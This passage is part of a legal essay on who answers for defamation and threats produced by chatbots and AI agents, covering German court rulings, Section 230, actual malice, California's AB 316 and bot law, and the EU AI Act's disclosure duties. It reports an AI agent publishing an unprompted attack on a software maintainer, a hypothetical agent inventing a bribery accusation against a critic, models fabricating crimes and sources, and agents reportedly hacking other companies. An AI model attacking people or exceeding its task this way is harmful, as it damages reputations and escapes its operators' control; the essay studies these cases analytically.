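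Higher courts may settle some of this. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how it distinguishes the two.

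The Hamburg and Munich decisions are interim rulings, made quickly and on limited evidence, and German procedure does not allow appeals against such rulings to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm case was an ordinary lawsuit, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final, with permission to appeal to that court. An appeal may produce the first authoritative German ruling on whose statements a chatbot makes, though the case concerns misleading advertising rather than an attack on somebody's reputation.

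### Section 230 in the United States

American law gives online services broader protection than German law does. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider or user of an online service counts as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A content provider is any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a user defames someone on X, the target can sue the user but generally not X, even after X has received a complaint. Under European hosting rules, a platform loses its protection if it learns of illegal content and fails to act promptly.

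Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers depends on whether someone else supplied them. The argument against coverage is that the company's model composes the sentence, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said that it does not protect generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that generates poetry or polemics does more than select and digest other people's content. His remark was not a ruling, and the court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

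The opposing argument is that a model has no information of its own. It learned from text that other people wrote, it often summarises their web pages, and it responds to a user's prompt. American courts have also protected automated excerpts. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man complained that Google's preview of a legal digest joined the end of an entry about indecency with a child to the name of his unrelated lawsuit. A federal appeals court ruled for Google, although the preview gave a false impression that the digest did not.

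That case looks a lot like the Munich one, but every word of the preview came from the digest, in the same order. A generated accusation may have no such source. The model learned its vocabulary from other people, but someone who makes a threatening letter out of newspaper clippings is still responsible for the threat.

A test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) would help to divide the cases. Under that test, a service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A company has a serious argument for protection when its overview accurately summarises a defamatory page, because the page's author supplied the defamatory part, but a very weak one when the accusation originated with the model. The facts in the Munich and Berlin cases differ in roughly this way.

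Section 230 also protects users, which could help an operator trying to launder responsibility. Courts have applied it to individuals who repost other people's defamatory messages. The campaign consultant might say that he only passed on material from another content provider, the company whose model wrote it. That defense would probably fail if he had told the agent to accuse the critic. It should also fail if he had told it to "make our critic regret this", because he was partly responsible for creating whatever the agent then wrote. But someone who asks a chatbot a neutral question about the critic and reposts its false answer has a better defense. If courts accepted it, the critic would have to sue the AI company.

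Even without the protection of Section 230, a defendant is liable for defamation only if the target proves the ordinary elements, including fault.

### One accusation, four ways of publishing it

Suppose the false statement that the critic takes bribes reaches the public in four different ways. The words and the harm are the same each time, but the campaign's link to them is not:

| How the accusation appears | Best route to the campaign | The campaign's best objection |
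| --- | --- | --- |
| A press officer posts it on the campaign's account | An employer's liability for its employee | She was pursuing a private grudge, outside her job |
| A script posts a line that the consultant wrote and scheduled | The script is his tool | Almost none |
| The chatbot on the campaign's website tells it to a visitor | The campaign's own statement, made with a tool | The visitor provoked the answer |
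| An AI agent posts it under its own name, on its own account | The agent is the campaign's tool, if the critic can prove who ran it | Nobody presented the words as the campaign's |

The script is the easiest case because a human chose both the words and the means of delivering them. The campaign didn't choose the press officer's words, but it hired her to speak for it, and she is also liable.

Visitors find the chatbot's words on the campaign's website, under its name, although nobody at the campaign chose them either. That was enough to hold Air Canada and the clinic in Hamm responsible. The objection about provocation is stronger if the visitor supplied the accusation. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user gets by asking loaded questions. If a visitor tricks the chatbot into repeating an accusation and then posts a screenshot, she is the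 one who made it public.

Attribution is much harder when the agent has its own account. LG Hamburg relied on the fact that xAI presented the claim on an account it ran, and Google puts its overviews on its own search page. But MJ Rathbun's blog named nobody behind it, so a reasonable reader could not have seen any particular person taking responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh. It would therefore be hard to show that the operator adopted the attack when it appeared.

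The Munich court's point about control also fits such an agent less well. The court reasoned that only Google could influence the overviews, which made sense because Google develops the model, runs the service and publishes the result. Several companies' models and other people's software influenced what MJ Rathbun wrote, but only the operator gave it a task, a personality and a place to publish. The Hamm ruling is a better guide, since the clinic was responsible for its chatbot even though a contractor had built it.

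So a court could still treat the agent as the operator's tool, and the agent's separate name should matter no more than a human author's pen name. The main problem is proof, because the operator is anonymous. Shambaugh probably couldn't get damages from GitHub instead, because Section 230 protects it as the host of other people's content.

If a supporter sets up an agent without the campaign's involvement, an accusation the agent makes is the supporter's statement, and the campaign is right to disown it. That changes if the campaign commissioned the agent or reposts what it wrote. A campaign could exploit this distinction by vaguely encouraging its followers to run agents and never asking what the agents publish.

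### Responsibility for the words and for the system

HIIG distinguishes content responsibility, which means answering for a particular harmful statement, from system responsibility, which means answering for creating or running a system that can produce such statements.

HIIG favours system responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh because no human chose the words, but the German rulings show that content responsibility does not require such a choice. The courts attributed the accusation against the publisher to Google and the statement about Campact to xAI, although nobody at either company chose to make them. A human choice of words makes attribution easier, but operating the system and presenting its output can be enough.

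Content responsibility also lets the target seek an injunction to remove particular claims, which general safety duties may not. LG München I found that the European Union's AI Act offered the publisher only the option of complaining to a regulator, in addition to its ordinary legal rights. A regulator might eventually make a company test its product better, but the publisher wanted the accusation removed.

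But such an injunction is a poor way to control a system that writes a new answer every time. By the time of the judgment, Google was already showing different overviews about the publisher, including one that explicitly distinguished it from the dubious company. The court issued the injunction anyway, because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would repeat the old accusations. The injunction could not forbid every new falsehood that the same weakness might produce about the publisher or anyone else.

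System responsibility is better suited to that wider problem, and to parties only distantly connected to the words. It would be strange to call the attack on Shambaugh a statement by the companies whose models the agent used, since they did not choose its task or run its blog. It would make more sense to ask whether they should have made their models more reluctant to attack private individuals. A claim on that basis would be about how they designed and tested a product, so Shambaugh could make it without attributing any of the words to them.

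The blog post can count as the operator's statement because they ran the agent that published it, and they can separately be responsible for letting the agent publish without review. If a court refused to attribute the post to the operator, perhaps because the agent had rewritten its own instructions, Shambaugh could still complain about the missing review. He would then have to show that running the agent this way was careless, which German law does not require for an order to take the post down.

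## Can a defendant escape liability because no human meant the words?

In the United States, a person suing for defamation normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials must show "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. It does not require spite. A defendant is reckless if they seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. The plaintiff must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

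*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets states set a lower standard for defamation suits by private people, usually negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable publisher would. If the subject is of public concern, they must still prove actual malice to get punitive damages, or to get any damages without proof of harm. Someone who joins a single public controversy can become a public figure for that controversy. The critic in the invented campaign story might count as private if she had written one article, but as a public figure if she was leading the opposition to the candidate.

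Negligence applies reasonably well to machine-made statements because a court can examine how a company tested and supervised its chatbot without asking what anybody thought about a particular sentence. Actual malice is harder to apply because it depends on what somebody believed about a statement when publishing it, and nobody at the company may have seen a statement that a model composed. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying a model likely to produce falsehoods, or in failing to correct them after a complaint.

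A plaintiff can't easily prove knowledge by pointing out that the truth was somewhere in the model's training data. In *Sullivan*, the New York Times had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement it printed. The court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the guilty state of mind. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, similarly points out that the relevant knowledge is Google's as a company, not the AI's.

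The actual malice rule therefore gives operators a reason to stay ignorant. A consultant who makes up a bribery accusation against a critic knows it is false. If his AI agent makes it up and he never reads the post, the critic loses her most obvious proof of malice.

### The cases of Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck

In May 2025, a Georgia trial court issued the first American ruling in favour of an AI developer on these questions. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT generated a fictitious answer alleging that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement. Riehl was on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokespeople,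 according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Riehl found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI and lost without a trial, after both sides had gathered their evidence.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include accusations that he had raped a minor, taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them are true.

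On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The ruling decides only that Starbuck may proceed. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, a test that is easier to meet than the one in federal courts. For the purposes of its request, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

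| Issue | Walters, after the evidence | Starbuck, before the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact | Nothing yet shows which users saw which warnings |
| Publication | One journalist received the accusation and did not believe it | Other people may have received the accusations |
| Prior notice | Nobody at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this answer would probably be false | Starbuck had written to Google's lawyers before all 22 statements |
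| Malice | OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary | The responsible people may have known and done nothing |

The Georgia court also ruled against Walters on damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

Starbuck's evidence of publication may prove almost as weak. He says two people, whom he has not named, approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also relies on the AI's own "admission" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Under the rules for this early stage of the case, Adams accepted the number because it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and reported the figure correctly. Outside those rules, a number that a chatbot generates about itself deserves little more trust than Grok's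 "apology" did. If only Starbuck saw the statements, they were not published in the legal sense.

### Do warnings protect the company?

The warnings in Walters's case were unusually good because they went beyond OpenAI's general notices and addressed the specific answer Riehl was asking for. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed, as AEI, a Washington think tank, points out.

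The difference matters because a general notice takes almost no effort to add. According to Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if such disclaimers were enough to defeat liability. They probably shouldn't be enough, because an employer who reads that an applicant "may" have been convicted of fraud might well hire somebody else even without believing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* refers to an earlier argument on the blog that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. Delaware law also does not require proof that anyone believed the accusation.

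Google has made the same argument about its AI Overviews in an Illinois case. James Keene, an author who once worked undercover for the FBI, sued because the overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google replied that the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September 2026, the federal judge let part of the case proceed and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed question, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The Munich court rejected a similar argument about the same product.

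Warnings are an even weaker excuse for someone who republishes the output as his own. The consultant's agent posted its accusation on the campaign's account, where readers saw no notice that it might be invented.

### Whose knowledge counts, and of what?

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it invented things. The court answered that this rule would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he had none. He also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that Walters could not show actual malice because he had not even shown negligence.

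So the ruling does not establish that a developer who tries hard always avoids liability. A better-prepared plaintiff could have had an expert identify a cheap safeguard that OpenAI left out. Goldman's blog notes, however, that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it, so such a case may be hard to win.

A complaint makes fault easier to prove because it gives particular people knowledge of a particular problem. Starbuck first wrote publicly to Google in December 2023 about falsehoods from Bard, its earlier chatbot. An employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she told him that she had tried to help, had not succeeded, and had resigned. He then sent two complaints to Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the statements he is suing over appeared two days after the second. (Claims Journal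 describes the case as one about Bard, but Bard's statements are only part of the background.)

Starbuck will still have to connect these warnings to the right people. When the defendant is an institution, the people responsible for the publication must have had actual malice. A newspaper can usually name the editor who approved an article, but nobody at Google approved these statements. Google argued that telling its lawyers did not amount to telling the engineers in charge of the AI. Adams replied that creating and managing such a tool is a team effort, and she was not convinced that the legal department could be excluded from those responsible for policing the output. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could avoid knowledge by sending every complaint to people who cannot change the product.

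The content of the complaints raises a harder problem. Neither side gave Adams the text, and she assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might have identified the same accusations. Suppose they mentioned only false claims of sexual assault, and not the shooting that Google's AI also invented in October. Nobody at Google would have known that the shooting claim was false before the system generated it, but they would have known that the system was repeatedly accusing the same man of invented crimes. It seems fair to call that reckless if Google had a practical way to stop it. A strict reading of actual malice, which looks at each statement separately, would give the company a new defence each time the system invented another accusation.

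Two of Starbuck's other arguments look weaker. He says the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence. The admission may well be another fabrication, and only Google's records could show whether any person designed such a bias. Starbuck also says the AI fabricated its sources. A reporter's made-up source is good evidence of malice because the reporter knows he made it up, but the same inference doesn't follow for a model, which can fabricate a source without anybody knowing.

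Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, centres on notice. As a public figure for the purposes of his case, he also has to prove actual malice. He says he complained several times from May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for "an unknown error made by their Artificial Intelligence Platform". He alleges that Google was still publishing falsehoods about him in late September 2026. If Google did write that apology, it blamed the AI for the first statement but also acknowledged that the statement was wrong, so the apology would be evidence of fault the next time the accusation appeared.

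Not every target has to prove actual malice. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, sued Google in March 2025. It says its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the government had never sued the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River has customers who apparently acted on the falsehood, and it will need to prove only negligence to recover damages for the lost contracts if the court treats it as a private company.

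According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), losses like these make Wolf River's case considerably stronger. But the first major ruling was about which court should hear the case. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan found that Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, so it stayed in Minnesota's state courts. He did not decide whether Google had been careless.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

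In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 established this rule, which has been in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It would rule out the argument Air Canada seemed to be making, and the German clinic's plea that its chatbot had worked on its own.

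The statute expressly leaves other defences open. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, for example that a hacker took over the account, or that the critic had lost her job before the post appeared. He can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, perhaps by producing months of polite replies from the same agent. He can try to reduce his share of the liability by showing that someone else was at fault, such as a developer that concealed a known defect.

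A defendant who is barred from arguing that "the agent acted on its own" will most likely revive that defence through foreseeability, by arguing that "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do." The two claims are so similar that a lawyer can easily turn one into the other. The best way to separate them would be to allow evidence about the particular agent, including its test results, its earlier behaviour and the warnings that came with it. A general assertion that AI is unpredictable should not count, because it would excuse every operator, and an operator who knows that his system is unpredictable has more reason to check it.

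AB 316 also creates no new kind of liability. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of defamation, including fault. A defendant can still deny actual malice by saying he did not know the accusation was false, whether or not he wrote the words. California could not have abolished the actual malice requirement by statute, because the Supreme Court derived it from the First Amendment.

AB 316 may still influence juries. Some mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues blamed the AI itself, and the law at least prevents the defence from inviting real jurors to do the same.

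### An operator who gave only a vague goal

Suppose the consultant's campaign is in California and the critic sues the consultant over the false bribery accusation. The consultant had typed "make our critic regret this" and gone home.

If the woman is a private person, she has a good case in negligence. The consultant gave the agent a hostile goal aimed at her, let it post without approval, and checked nothing until morning. He could have foreseen this kind of harm, even if he could not have predicted an accusation of bribery. He can't argue, as OpenAI could about ChatGPT, that liability for every mistake would make the system impossible to run, because reading one post about one person takes a minute. Evidence that the agent had always been polite would help him only a little, because he had never before told it to make somebody suffer.

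If she is a public figure, his ignorance becomes a much better defence. Wanting her to regret her article doesn't prove he knew an accusation was false, and the Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate is not reckless by itself. She would need more evidence, such as an earlier smear that the agent had invented, or a developer's warning that it made up crimes when asked to attack people. The court also held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice, so a message telling the agent "don't show me what you find" would hurt his defence. The instruction that MJ Rathbun's operator gave, "you respond, dont ask me", is less damaging because it sounds like the operator just didn't want to spend time answering.

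The consultant's conduct after he learns of the post also matters. Adams notes that refusing to retract a falsehood can support an inference of malice. But American courts generally treat an unchanged web page as published once, on the day it appeared, so what he learns the next morning may come too late to show malice in the original post. If he leaves the agent running and it repeats the accusation in a new post, he no longer has that excuse. Google is in this position because its AI generates a new answer each time somebody asks.

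The actual malice rule protects a careless operator most when he attacks public officials and public figures, who are the people campaigns most want to attack. AB 316 bars him from arguing in his defense that the AI agent acted independently, but he still doesn't know what the agent wrote, because it wrote without him.

### When the machine makes a threat

Criminal liability usually depends even more on what the defendant was thinking. If the agent had instead written to the critic, at the consultant's request, that she would not live to see the election, his use of software would hardly matter. Courts have long held that someone who uses an unwitting messenger or a small child to commit a crime has committed it himself.

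With the vague instruction, a prosecutor would have to meet the standard set in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and some of them frightened her badly. Colorado's courts convicted him because a reasonable person would have seen the messages as threats. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the state also had to show he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that people would view his messages as threatening violence. The state did not have to show that he meant to frighten anyone.

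Counterman wrote his own messages, so the ruling does not settle how to treat someone who never saw the threat. The natural extension would be to ask whether the consultant was aware of a substantial risk that his agent would send one. If the risk never occurred to him, he would not be guilty, however foolish that was. If the agent had threatened an opponent the week before and he had left it running, the prosecutor would have a much better case.

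In an early example from February 2015, Dutch police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a programmer in Amsterdam, about an apparent death threat from his Twitter bot. The bot made new sentences from random pieces of his old tweets. It produced the message, which mentioned an event in the city, in an exchange with another bot. Van der Goot deleted the bot at the police's request.

It is hard to see how he could have been guilty. Dutch law requires intent for a criminal threat. Knowingly accepting a considerable chance of the result can count as intent, but few people would expect a collage of their own tweets to threaten anybody. The police still had good reason to question him, since people who saw the post couldn't tell that it was random. Their visit also ended any danger without anyone deciding whether he was at fault, which was possible only because they could find him.

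### Should courts judge AI by objective standards?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, people could gain immunity by using a program that has none. They propose holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use these programs to objective standards instead. A court could presume that a party intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could ask whether the party took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

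In defamation law, the actual malice rule protects human liberty, because people who fear a ruinous lawsuit over an honest mistake will stop discussing public affairs. A program has no liberty and cannot be frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin therefore think a defamatory model is more like a defectively designed product than a reckless journalist.

The proposal would change little for private targets, since negligence is already an objective standard. It matters for public figures and for threats, where ignorance now protects the operator. In those cases, it would remove the operator's incentive to avoid checking what the AI says.

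The most serious objection to holding the company liable is that the threat of a lawsuit can lead it to block true statements along with false ones. ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose the bribery. Hood threatened to sue. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped partway through any answer that would have contained his name or a few others. A block like that prevents the false claim, but it also prevents a true account of what Hood did.

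Broad liability could make such blocks common. The seventh, eighth and ninth lawsuits will not bankrupt anybody, but The Volokh Conspiracy warns that once courts allow any claims over AI output, many more will follow, sound or not. Some will concern exaggeration. The blog's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes what it counts as the eighth and ninth American claims, in which AI summaries allegedly overstated the accusations in real documents. A company's safest response would be to stop summarising accusations against named people, including accurate ones against politicians. This would mostly harm readers, who have an interest in hearing about public affairs whether or not the author is human.

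In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, the law professor Eugene Volokh reports that Goldberg, a tort scholar, agrees that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but thinks the prospects are in some ways less grim than Volokh supposes. Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts also declined to treat chatbot output as speech, the constitutional case for requiring actual malice would be weaker.

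The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose chatbot than for an agent that someone has directed at a critic. A developer cannot check millions of answers to strangers, so if the law punished every error, the developer would make the chatbot refuse many lawful questions. An operator can require his agent to get approval before it accuses a named person of a crime. This precaution suppresses almost no valuable speech, because he can still read the accusation, check it and publish it himself. Courts could require it of operators under an objective standard, while holding a developer liable only on proof that it ignored a specific complaint or left out a workable safeguard.

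For public figures, though, only the courts can make that change, and they would have to decide that *Sullivan* does not protect someone who publishes accusations without reading them. A respectable argument for this is that the Supreme Court wanted to give people room for honest mistakes in public debate, and the consultant had not made a mistake about whether the critic took bribes, because he had not considered the question.

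## What do rules requiring bots to identify themselves achieve?

A lawsuit comes after the harm and needs a defendant. Legislators and platforms have tried to act earlier by making bots identify themselves. Most of their rules require a label disclosing that an account is automated or that content was made with AI. Far fewer require disclosing whose bot it is, which the target of harmful speech needs to know to complain to somebody.

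MJ Rathbun's website described it as an AI agent before it attacked Scott Shambaugh, and Shambaugh cited that description when he closed its request. Everyone in the discussion therefore knew that MJ Rathbun was a bot, but Shambaugh still had nobody to ask for a retraction.

### California's bot law

The best-known American rule is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect in July 2019. It defines a bot as an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California if the user intends both to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote.

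Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that an account is a bot avoids liability under this law. The notice doesn't have to name whoever runs the account. The law imposes no duties on platforms or web hosts.

These conditions leave out most of the harmful speech an agent might produce. The attack on Shambaugh had nothing to do with a sale or an election. In the hypothetical campaign case, the consultant's agent did try to influence voters, but it posted on the campaign's account. If staff regularly post there too, the account probably isn't a bot under the statute. The consultant also openly acknowledged the agent's involvement, since his whole defence was to blame it.

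He could have complied fully with the law by putting "automated account" on the profile, and still have said that the machine had reached its own conclusion. The label would not protect him against a defamation claim, though, because the statute's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

The statute sets no penalty of its own, and there seems to be no publicly known case of California enforcing it. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) would have widened the definition of a bot to include applications as well as accounts, if a reasonable person could believe they were human. According to the Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025), a committee held back the bill in August 2025.

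### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's rules cover much more speech. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes three duties that matter for harmful speech:

- Developers must design chatbots and agents so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.
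- Developers must put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect them.
- Operators must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

All three duties now apply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed only the requirement for machine-readable marks, and only for systems on the market before 2 August. That grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

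#### Whom an agent acts for

On their face, these rules only require bots to disclose that a machine is involved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further for AI agents. Developers must design agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. The guidelines expressly include coding agents and social media bots that can interact with people, so they would cover an agent like MJ Rathbun.

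This is the most useful rule for a target, but its legal basis is weak. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Article 50, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, requires developers to ensure that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not mention the person behind the system. A court could reasonably decide that the Commission had added a duty that the legislators left out.

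The duty also falls on the developer, who usually can't know who will run the agent. The developer can build in a statement such as "I am an AI agent acting for", but the operator has to complete it and could type a false name. An operator running the software on his own computer may be able to delete the statement. It may also be unclear who the developer is. Article 50 covers free and open-source AI systems, but the Commission exempts people who only supply open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. A hobbyist's agent may combine a free program with models from several companies, and each supplier could say that somebody else made the system.

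#### The exception for reviewed text

Operators don't have to label AI-generated text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects a real review, including a fact check. A quick read for spelling mistakes does not count, and neither does a review by another AI system. The identity and contact details of whoever has editorial responsibility should be easy to find, although an operator can give a job title instead of a person's name.

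The exception to the labelling rule is more useful for assigning responsibility than the rule itself. To publish text without a label, a campaign has to check it and tell the public who answers for it, but it can avoid both by adding a label. The consultant, who went home without reading anything, would have had to label the accusation against the critic, and the label would have supported his claim that nobody at the campaign wrote it.

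The campaign would find it harder to escape the labelling duty. An organisation counts as the operator if it decided to use the system and how, even if it had no technical control over the output. Its employees are not separate operators, so the campaign could not pass the duty to a junior staffer. But a company that commissions an advertising agency and makes no decisions about how the agency uses AI is not the operator, so a campaign could avoid the duty by hiring an agency and never asking how it uses AI.

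#### What falls outside

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label AI content. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The exemption would probably also cover a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator, though not the developer of the software. Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under Article 50 either, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

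The two laws would apply to some familiar kinds of speech roughly as follows:

| Speech | California's law | Article 50, where EU law applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bots pose as ordinary voters to spread lies about a candidate | Unlawful if the operator hides that they are bots in order to deceive voters | The bots must disclose that they are AI, and the campaign must label political text that nobody reviewed |
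| The consultant's agent accuses the critic on the campaign's account | Probably not covered, because staff post there too | The campaign must label the post |
| A hobbyist's agent attacks a volunteer on a blog and links to it in a discussion | Not covered, because no sale or vote is involved | The agent must disclose itself in the discussion, but the hobbyist is probably exempt from labelling the blog |
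| An agent threatens someone in a private message | Not covered unless the aim is to affect a sale or vote | The agent must disclose itself, but there is no labelling duty because nobody published the message |

On the Commission's reading, every agent that has to disclose itself should also say whom it acts for.

#### Enforcement so far

Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the rules can complain to a national authority. But in July 2026, most member states were not on track to set up those authorities by the August deadline, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

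The Commission's AI Office supervises only systems whose developer also made the underlying model and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Grok on X seems to fit both descriptions.

No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 in its first four months, which is too short a time to conclude much. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Act was facing its first test. That test concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), rather than bots failing to identify themselves, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

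### What platforms require

Platforms can ask for more than legislators do because they set the terms for opening an account. They change those terms often, and the versions described here date from 2025.

X came closest to making bot operators identify themselves. Under its developer policy, anyone running a bot through its API had to state clearly what the account was and who was responsible for it. X also offered a profile label that marked an account as automated and linked to the manager's account. But the manager's account could also be pseudonymous, so the link might not reveal who ran the bot.

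GitHub's terms let people run "machine accounts" for automated tasks. A human had to set up the account, accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account did. If MJ Rathbun's operator accepted terms like these, they agreed to take responsibility for the agent before it wrote about Shambaugh. But they made that agreement with GitHub, which did not have to tell Shambaugh who they were, and an email address might not have identified them.

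Meta's rule for labelling content required Facebook and Instagram users to disclose realistic video or audio that they had made or altered with AI, and Meta could penalise those who didn't. The rule didn't cover an agent that posted only text. Meta was stricter about political advertisers, who had to confirm their identity and display who had paid for their ads. That requirement did reveal who was responsible, and it applied whether or not anyone used AI.

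Bluesky's guidance told developers that a bot should interact only with people who had tagged it, and that Bluesky might take it down otherwise. This rule would have helped someone in Shambaugh's position more than a label, at least on Bluesky, because it keeps bots from approaching people who haven't tagged them.

Reddit left many decisions about bot disclosure to the volunteers who moderate its forums, and a 2025 case shows the limits of that approach. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as people with traumatic experiences. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated comments, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action. It knew whom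 to threaten because the researchers had come forward. An operator who doesn't come forward risks only losing the account, and can usually open another.

### Do labels change what people believe?

The best direct test found that labels made no difference to persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-generated message about a public policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

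The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on this. Nor did they change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so the lack of effect was not simply due to people missing or doubting the labels.

This is good evidence about policy arguments, but it may not carry over to personal attacks. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers chose less polarising issues and that the messages were deliberately factual and logical. A reader can judge such an argument without caring who wrote it. Attributing the message to a human expert made no difference either. An accusation of bribery is different, because most readers can't check it and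 have to decide whether to trust the source.

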